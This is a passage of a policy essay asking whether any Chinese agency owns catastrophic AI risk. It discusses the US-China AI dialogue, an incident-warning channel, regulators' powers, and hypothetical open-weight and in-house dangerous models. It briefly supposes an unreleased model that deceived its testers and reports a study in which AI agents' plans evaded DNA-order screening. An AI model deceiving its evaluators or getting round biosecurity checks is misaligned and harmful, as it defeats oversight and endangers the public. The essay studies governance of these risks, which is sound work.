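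The Foreign Ministry's public statements show that it controls little of this. On 28 September its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, welcomed the dialogue but repeated that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). On 8 October a reporter asked when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Another spokesperson, Mao Ning, suggested asking the "competent department" (主管部门), according to the financial news site Wallstreetcn. Chinese spokespeople use this phrase when another agency is responsible for a subject, and here it most likely meant the Commerce Ministry.

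### Why He Lifeng leads

He Lifeng's selection could mean that Beijing sees AI as an economic issue. He used to run the NDRC, and a protégé of his runs it now. If the leadership thought the NDRC should coordinate frontier safety, He would be a natural choice to send.

The simpler explanation is that Beijing chose He Lifeng because Trump chose Bessent. He Lifeng was already Bessent's counterpart on trade, and Chinese officials care about matching rank and role. For this reason, Sheehan predicted the pairing before the talks began. If the Americans had sent a national security adviser, Beijing might well have sent a diplomat. The choice is therefore better evidence of who can deal with Washington than of who is responsible for dangerous models in China.

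The rest of He's delegation would be more informative, but neither the Xinhua report nor the Commerce Ministry's statement lists its members. The presence of a CAC official would suggest interest in testing models, and that of a Ministry of State Security official would suggest a focus on cyberattacks. Asia Society planned to watch for Zeng Yi, whose presence would show that Beijing wanted a delegate who knows the research on loss of control.

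As a vice premier and Politburo member, He Lifeng can report to the top leadership and probably get a quick answer from the NDRC. His rank helps less with the CAC, which answers to a different part of the Party. To promise to test chatbots or hold back a release, he would need the agreement of people outside his usual field.

### Who would answer an American warning

On 10 or 11 November Bessent told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations that the two countries were building a direct channel for promptly warning each other of serious AI incidents, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik. EconoTimes reported a week later that neither government had said who would staff it, which incidents would count or what should happen after a warning. Bessent also expected the talks to cover pre-release checks on advanced systems, a subject China's public summary did not list.

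The staffing of the new channel matters in an emergency. Suppose an agent built on a Chinese open-weight model starts breaking into American hospitals, and Washington sends a warning. A trade official who received it would have to find somebody who can tell whether the attack is deliberate, and then somebody who can call the developer. The CAC's incident centre has the best technical contacts, but China has not publicly connected it to the channel.

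China would find it even harder to warn the United States, because a Chinese developer whose unreleased model had deceived its testers would have no clear duty to tell its own government. He Lifeng might therefore have nothing to pass on. Christopher LaRoche, cited by EconoTimes, also points out that the two countries have no shared criteria for which incidents to report, and that one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. Washington and Moscow faced the same risk of mistaking an accident for an attack during the Cold War, but each government knew which of its officials controlled its missiles.

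## Whether any single agency owns the issue

On the public evidence, no Chinese agency owns the risk of a catastrophe from advanced AI. The argument for this is short:

1. An owner needs a mandate for catastrophic AI risk, the expertise to assess it, the power to stop a model, and the rank to direct other agencies.
2. No Chinese body has all four.
3. So the risk has no owner.

The premises imply that no single agency owns frontier AI safety. To dispute this, one would have to show that an agency could own the issue without everything on the list, or that one already has it all.

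### Whether an owner needs all four

Of the conditions for owning the issue, high rank is the easiest to dispute, because nuclear regulators do well without it. But even without that condition, no agency would meet the rest. The CAC would come closest, since it can keep a chatbot off the market, but it has no published mandate to look for catastrophic capabilities and little expertise in biology.

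A better objection is that the four things needn't belong to one body. Surgeons can safely rely on blood tests they couldn't run themselves because hospitals require the laboratory to phone the ward at once about a dangerous result. China has capable laboratories and a regulator that can act, but no published rule requires the laboratories to report dangerous results to the regulator. With such a rule, China might manage the risk quite well without a single owner, and the first premise would be too strict.

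### Which body has what

| Body | Mandate for catastrophic AI risk | Expertise | Power to stop a model | Rank over other agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party commissions | None published | Borrowed from their offices | Yes, in practice | Yes |
| CAC | Regulates AI services, with no published duty on catastrophe | Good on networks, weak on biology | Yes, for public services | Only through the commission above it |
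| TC260 | Describes the risk | Varied, through its members | No | No |
| MIIT and its institutes | Lead on AI ethics review | Strong on software testing | Indirect, through telecoms licences | No |
| State-backed laboratories | None | The best published record | No | No |
| State security and police | Cyberattacks and crime | Strong on hacking | Indirect, through investigations | No |
| NDRC | Coordinates AI Plus | Little | No | Informal influence |
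| Science ministry | Advises the leadership | Good access to researchers | Only over its own grants | Only through the commission above it |
| Commerce ministry | Controls technology exports | Little | Possibly, for exports | No |
| Biosafety authorities | Biological dangers, with no published AI role | Strong on pathogens | Over laboratories, not models | No |
| CnAISDA | Speaks to foreign institutes | Through its members | No | No |

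The column on stopping power is the most reliable and the column on mandates is the least, since a mandate could be secret. But if the responsible office were secret, developers couldn't report alarming findings to it.

The CAC and the cyberspace commission are the best candidate for a single owner if they are treated as one body, which is reasonable because the CAC is the commission's office. Together they have high rank and can block public chatbots, but they lack a published mandate to handle catastrophic risks and the specialists to judge a model's knowledge of virology. The Party could supply the mandate with a one-page document, but building the expertise would take years.

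### The biosafety authorities

China has a separate system for biological dangers. Under its Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, the Party's top national security body makes the main decisions. A coordination mechanism brings together the health, agriculture, science and foreign ministries and the armed forces. The law covers epidemics, laboratory safety, biotechnology research and bioterrorism, but it doesn't mention AI.

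These authorities have no visible role in judging AI models. A technical centre of the health ministry helped write TC260's guide on using AI applications safely, but that guide is for organisations that use AI. The Biosecurity Law forbids helping anyone obtain biological weapons by any means. A prosecutor could use this ban against a developer who knowingly helped a terrorist, but it would be hard to apply to a developer who published a general-purpose model with millions of legitimate users.

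The National Security Commission also has AI on its agenda, so the same leaders could ask the virologists and the AI testers to work together. They have not publicly announced any such request.

Scientists have moved faster. In July 2026 BAAI and Peking University reported a test of 11 commercial models acting as agents for users without training in biology. According to China Science Daily's *敲响警钟* (2026), all 11 produced plans that got past a standard tool for screening DNA orders. Two American models also gave fairly complete laboratory instructions, and the researchers confirmed with harmless substitutes that the assembly worked. They call for developers to test for such abilities before deployment and for a standard governance framework. The newspaper's account doesn't mention any government biosafety body.

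### A dangerous model with open weights

A developer in Hangzhou plans to publish the weights of its best model in two weeks. Its biologists have just found that the model, after some retraining, can guide an amateur through growing a dangerous virus.

At first, only the developer and any outside testers it has hired know of the danger. The CAC may be reviewing the company's chatbot, but the filing standard doesn't require questions about pathogens. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) might hear of the release, but not of the danger. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), a joint notice with the science ministry from 16 October, proposes export controls on 23 AI technologies. Since that day, exporters have had to register before exporting any of them. According to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), the list covers models with more than 2 trillion parameters (the numbers that training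 adjusts).

The registration form has fields for the recipient, the intended use and the expected price. Those fields suit a sale better than a free download, so a developer could reasonably doubt whether it has to register before uploading weights.

Several groups could judge the finding. Shanghai AI Laboratory has a method for it, the BAAI team has recent experience, and government virologists could estimate how much the model's advice would help. But none of them has a right to see the model, and the developer doesn't have to consult them.

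Stopping the release is harder. The CAC could pressure the company, which would probably comply because it will need approval for its next chatbot. However, the filing rules don't clearly cover publishing weights. Export controls look like a better tool, because a public upload also sends the model abroad. According to Xinhua, MOFCOM's spokesperson said export controls should help keep AI under human control and warned about non-state actors obtaining dangerous technology.

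But the spokesperson also promised automatic licences for developers who open-source their AI, so they could generally export as soon as they filed. The controls would not cover models that are already public. The government could therefore look at very large open models before release, but it has nearly promised not to refuse them. Officials could reverse that position if they learned of an emergency.

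Size is also a poor measure of danger, since a small model trained on virology papers could be more useful to a terrorist than a huge chatbot. Other items on the draft list address dangerous capabilities more directly. China would ban the export of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and restrict the export of AI technology that helps find software flaws. The list also includes technologies related to pathogens, but under biomedicine. It isn't obvious that a general-purpose model would fall under any of these items just because it can do what they describe.

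Hangzhou might add its own check through a draft AI regulation that would introduce graded safety assessments for open-source AI (黄, 2026, *首次将“开源开放”设为独立章节 杭州“AI新规”请你来提意见*). The city's planning commission wrote the draft to promote the industry, and 黄 doesn't mention whether a bad grade would block a release.

A senior Party leader could still stop the upload, but somebody would have to reach that leader within two weeks with a convincing explanation.

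### A dangerous model used only in-house

A developer in Shenzhen has an unreleased model that has been writing the company's code for six months. During a security exercise, engineers find that it can break into almost any corporate network they give it. The company has no plans to sell the model.

Outsiders would probably not find out about a problem with a model that a company keeps to itself, because the CAC's filing rules exempt such models. The company's ethics committee may learn of it at its next review, but the committee's members work for the company. China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, a measure Anthropic has advocated, although its standards let developers commission outside assessments, according to The Straits Times.

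Large private companies in China usually have an internal Party organisation that could pass a warning upwards, but its secretary is more likely to know about personnel than about software exploits. The police can inspect a company's network under the graded protection system, but they would mainly check how well the company protects itself, while the danger here is to people outside it.

If the authorities did hear about this case, they could judge it well. Sheehan writes that the MSS takes part in testing and evaluation related to cyber vulnerabilities, and CNCERT/CC has engineers who would understand the finding quickly. They would have more trouble with a model that had learned to deceive its testers, because fewer people anywhere know how to measure deception.

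Officials could also have the model switched off within hours, because it runs on one company's servers. Their legal basis might be weak if the model had not carried out an attack, but few Chinese companies would challenge the order in court. A bigger worry is that the security services might prefer to use the model themselves.

The two cases therefore need different remedies. Officials have a reasonable chance of hearing about the Hangzhou release, but they would have little time to act and no good legal tool. In Shenzhen they have the tools but probably won't hear about the case. A review before publication would help in Hangzhou, and a duty to report dangerous capabilities would help in both cities. Putting one agency in charge without either measure would change very little.

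### Four views of who is in charge

Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" between those who can evaluate models and those who have power over them. It divides the work into five functions: technical evaluation, national security, industrial policy, diplomacy and political decisions. No single body in China or the United States combines all five. This account fits both test cases, and because it also applies to the United States, it is hard to dismiss as a complaint about the Chinese system.

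However, Asia Society was asking whether the two governments could negotiate and keep an agreement. A negotiator needs to speak for industry, the security services and the leadership. An agency needs much less authority to pause one dangerous model, so the gap may be smaller within China than it looks to a foreign negotiator.

Sheehan's map shows a working division of labour. The CAC leads on mandatory testing, and the NDRC coordinates policy among the ministries. He places both slightly above the other agencies because of their power and importance on AI. He also expects TC260's new working group on AI safety to become a key part of how the party-state understands frontier risks. If he is right, China has most of the institutions it needs and may only have to coordinate them.

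The connection, though, is the least certain part of the map. Sheehan says the NDRC's role was never made public, and he doesn't know how well it works. He drew the map to help American officials choose whom to talk to, so it shows who would be useful on each subject. It doesn't show who would decide if the CAC wanted to delay a model and the NDRC wanted it released.

Others think the CAC already owns the issue in practice. One example is Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026), where a "Mythos moment" would be the arrival of a Chinese model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Asia Society also describes CAC filing as the primary clearance mechanism for generative AI services. The case for this view is strong because no other agency routinely makes AI companies wait for permission.

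But the Hangzhou developer could probably avoid that check, and the Shenzhen developer would never face it. The legal basis is also modest. The lawyer Zeng Lin points out in *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026), an article in the prosecutors' newspaper 检察日报, that the Interim Measures rank only as a departmental rule. Such a rule is quick to write, which has helped the CAC so far, but it can't reorganise the government or give the CAC authority over other ministries.

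The last view is that China has deliberately divided responsibility among agencies and can centralize it when necessary. Asia Society's phrase "fragmented by design" and the choice of a loose network for CnAISDA support the first half of this view. The second half also has support, because the leadership gave the NDRC its coordinating role soon after ChatGPT appeared, without waiting for a law.

This is the hardest of the four to refute, since a secretive system can always have a plan. But it has a serious weakness, because the Party can confer a mandate and rank overnight but would need longer to build a team of experienced evaluators. It will act only once somebody has raised the alarm, which the engineers in Shenzhen have no duty to do. An arrangement can also be deliberate without being good for safety. If Xi divides AI among several leaders so that none becomes too powerful, the division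 may achieve that and still leave nobody watching for a dangerous model.

### Proposals for a single body

Chinese scholars have proposed a national AI office to oversee the field. A team led by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences included it in a model law published in 2023, after the State Council announced that it would work towards an AI law. The draft would also have required companies to get a permit to develop or provide AI products on a "negative list" of higher-risk uses, and set lighter rules for other products. Six specialists discussed the draft in DigiChina's *Forum* (2023).

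Permits for development are the most valuable part of this idea. An office that could refuse them would have a legal mandate and the power to stop a model, including the Shenzhen model, which the CAC's filing rules do not cover. How much the office could help prevent a catastrophe would depend on whether the negative list included capabilities such as hacking and help with pathogens, and whether the office could hire people to test for them. It would also need support from a Party commission, because a new state office would struggle to overrule the NDRC or the police.

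The government has not adopted the proposal, and other scholars have taken different approaches. In October 2026, four institutes at or linked to Zhejiang University released version 1.0 of their own draft AI law. According to Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026), scholars said the draft responded to companies' complaints about duplicate compliance work, too many procedures before launch and heavy burdens on small firms.

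Those complaints are a commercial argument for a single regulator, because a start-up would much rather satisfy one office than four. But a law written mainly to reduce the burden on companies could merge the existing checks into one quick check of content, without changing how catastrophic risk is handled.

### The AI law in 2026

Work on a general AI law picked up during 2026, but nobody has published an official draft or a date for passing the law. In March the justice minister, He Rong, said the government would speed up research on AI legislation that year, Caixin reported. Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026) quotes two annual plans that followed on 11 May. In one, the State Council promised to accelerate "comprehensive legislation" for the healthy development of AI. In the other, the legislature's standing committee was more cautious, listing AI among its preparatory projects,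 which drafters should work on promptly and lawmakers would deliberate if circumstances allowed.

In August, Sun Xiaobo, the Foreign Ministry official responsible for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was accelerating research into broader legislation, according to The Straits Times. In November, the NDRC's Wang Ruomeng promised faster work on the law, and the plans also included safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life cycle of AI. If that cycle includes internal research, the law could close the gap in the Shenzhen case.

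On 6 November, the standing committee of China's legislature ratified the agreement on the World AI Cooperation Organization, Xinhua reported. The legislature has not yet created a domestic AI regulator.

Legal scholars disagree about how much a law should settle. Zhi Zhenfeng, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told Legal Daily that China should start with rules for particular sectors and pass a unified law when the time is right. In his view, the right time depends on how well lawmakers understand the technology, its uses and the existing rules. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), which carries English excerpts from the interview, argues that sector rules are more precise and avoid being too general.

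That advice works well for AI in hospitals or banks but poorly for a frontier model, which belongs to no sector until somebody decides what to use it for. The article in 检察日报 similarly says of AI risks in general that a "governance gap" (治理鸿沟) easily opens between departments when each legislates only for its own area.

Zhi wants to move algorithm filing and security assessment into higher-ranking legislation within three to five years. This would strengthen the CAC's position, but three years is a long time at the pace AI is developing in 2026. In the same interview, Dai Xin of Peking University said the law should set out who has the power to decide each kind of question, and by what procedure. For catastrophic risk, that would be more useful than another list of principles. A clause naming the office to call about a dangerous model and setting a deadline for its response would help both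 developers described above.

### Whether one owner would be better

The case for a single owner is that decisions would be faster and responsibility clearer. Two weeks is enough time to test a model and decide whether to release it, but not if officials spend the first week working out who decides. Officials would also find it harder to assume that somebody else is handling the problem. After an accident the leadership would know whom to blame, which officials would take seriously in a system that punishes failure.

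The case against a single owner is that every plausible candidate has a blind spot. The CAC, for example, might treat a dangerous model as merely a chatbot with objectionable output, and the biosafety authorities could overlook a cyberattack. When several agencies look at a model, one may notice what another has missed. A single owner would also be easier to target with lobbying. If the head of that agency wanted a Chinese model to beat American ones, nobody else would have the standing to object.

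The United States had a similar problem with nuclear power. Its Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear energy and regulated its safety. Critics thought the commission put promotion ahead of safety, and in 1974 Congress gave the two jobs to separate agencies.

These are good reasons to worry about putting a bad agency in charge, but they are weak arguments for the present arrangement. Having several regulators helps with catastrophic risk only if they look for it. The CAC and MIIT's institutes test many of the same models for much the same content and data problems, while no agency has a published duty to check whether the models could help someone develop a pathogen. China therefore has many of the drawbacks of overlapping regulators, including the paperwork that companies complain about, without independent checks on catastrophic risk.

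A narrower kind of ownership would probably work better than either extreme. One office would receive every warning about a dangerous capability and could pause a model for, say, 30 days, whether or not the developer meant to release it. State laboratories would test the model so the office wouldn't have to, the biosafety and security agencies would advise on the threat, and a Party commission would settle any dispute before the pause ended. The CAC is the obvious candidate because it already has the contacts and a commission above it.

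This would have drawbacks. Some pauses would be unnecessary, and a month's delay matters to a company whose rival is about to launch. Developers might also hesitate to confide in the agency that censors their chatbots. And the CAC could pause models for political reasons unrelated to safety. Requiring it to send the technical grounds for each pause to the testers and the commission would limit that risk, but outsiders would have trouble checking in a system this secretive.
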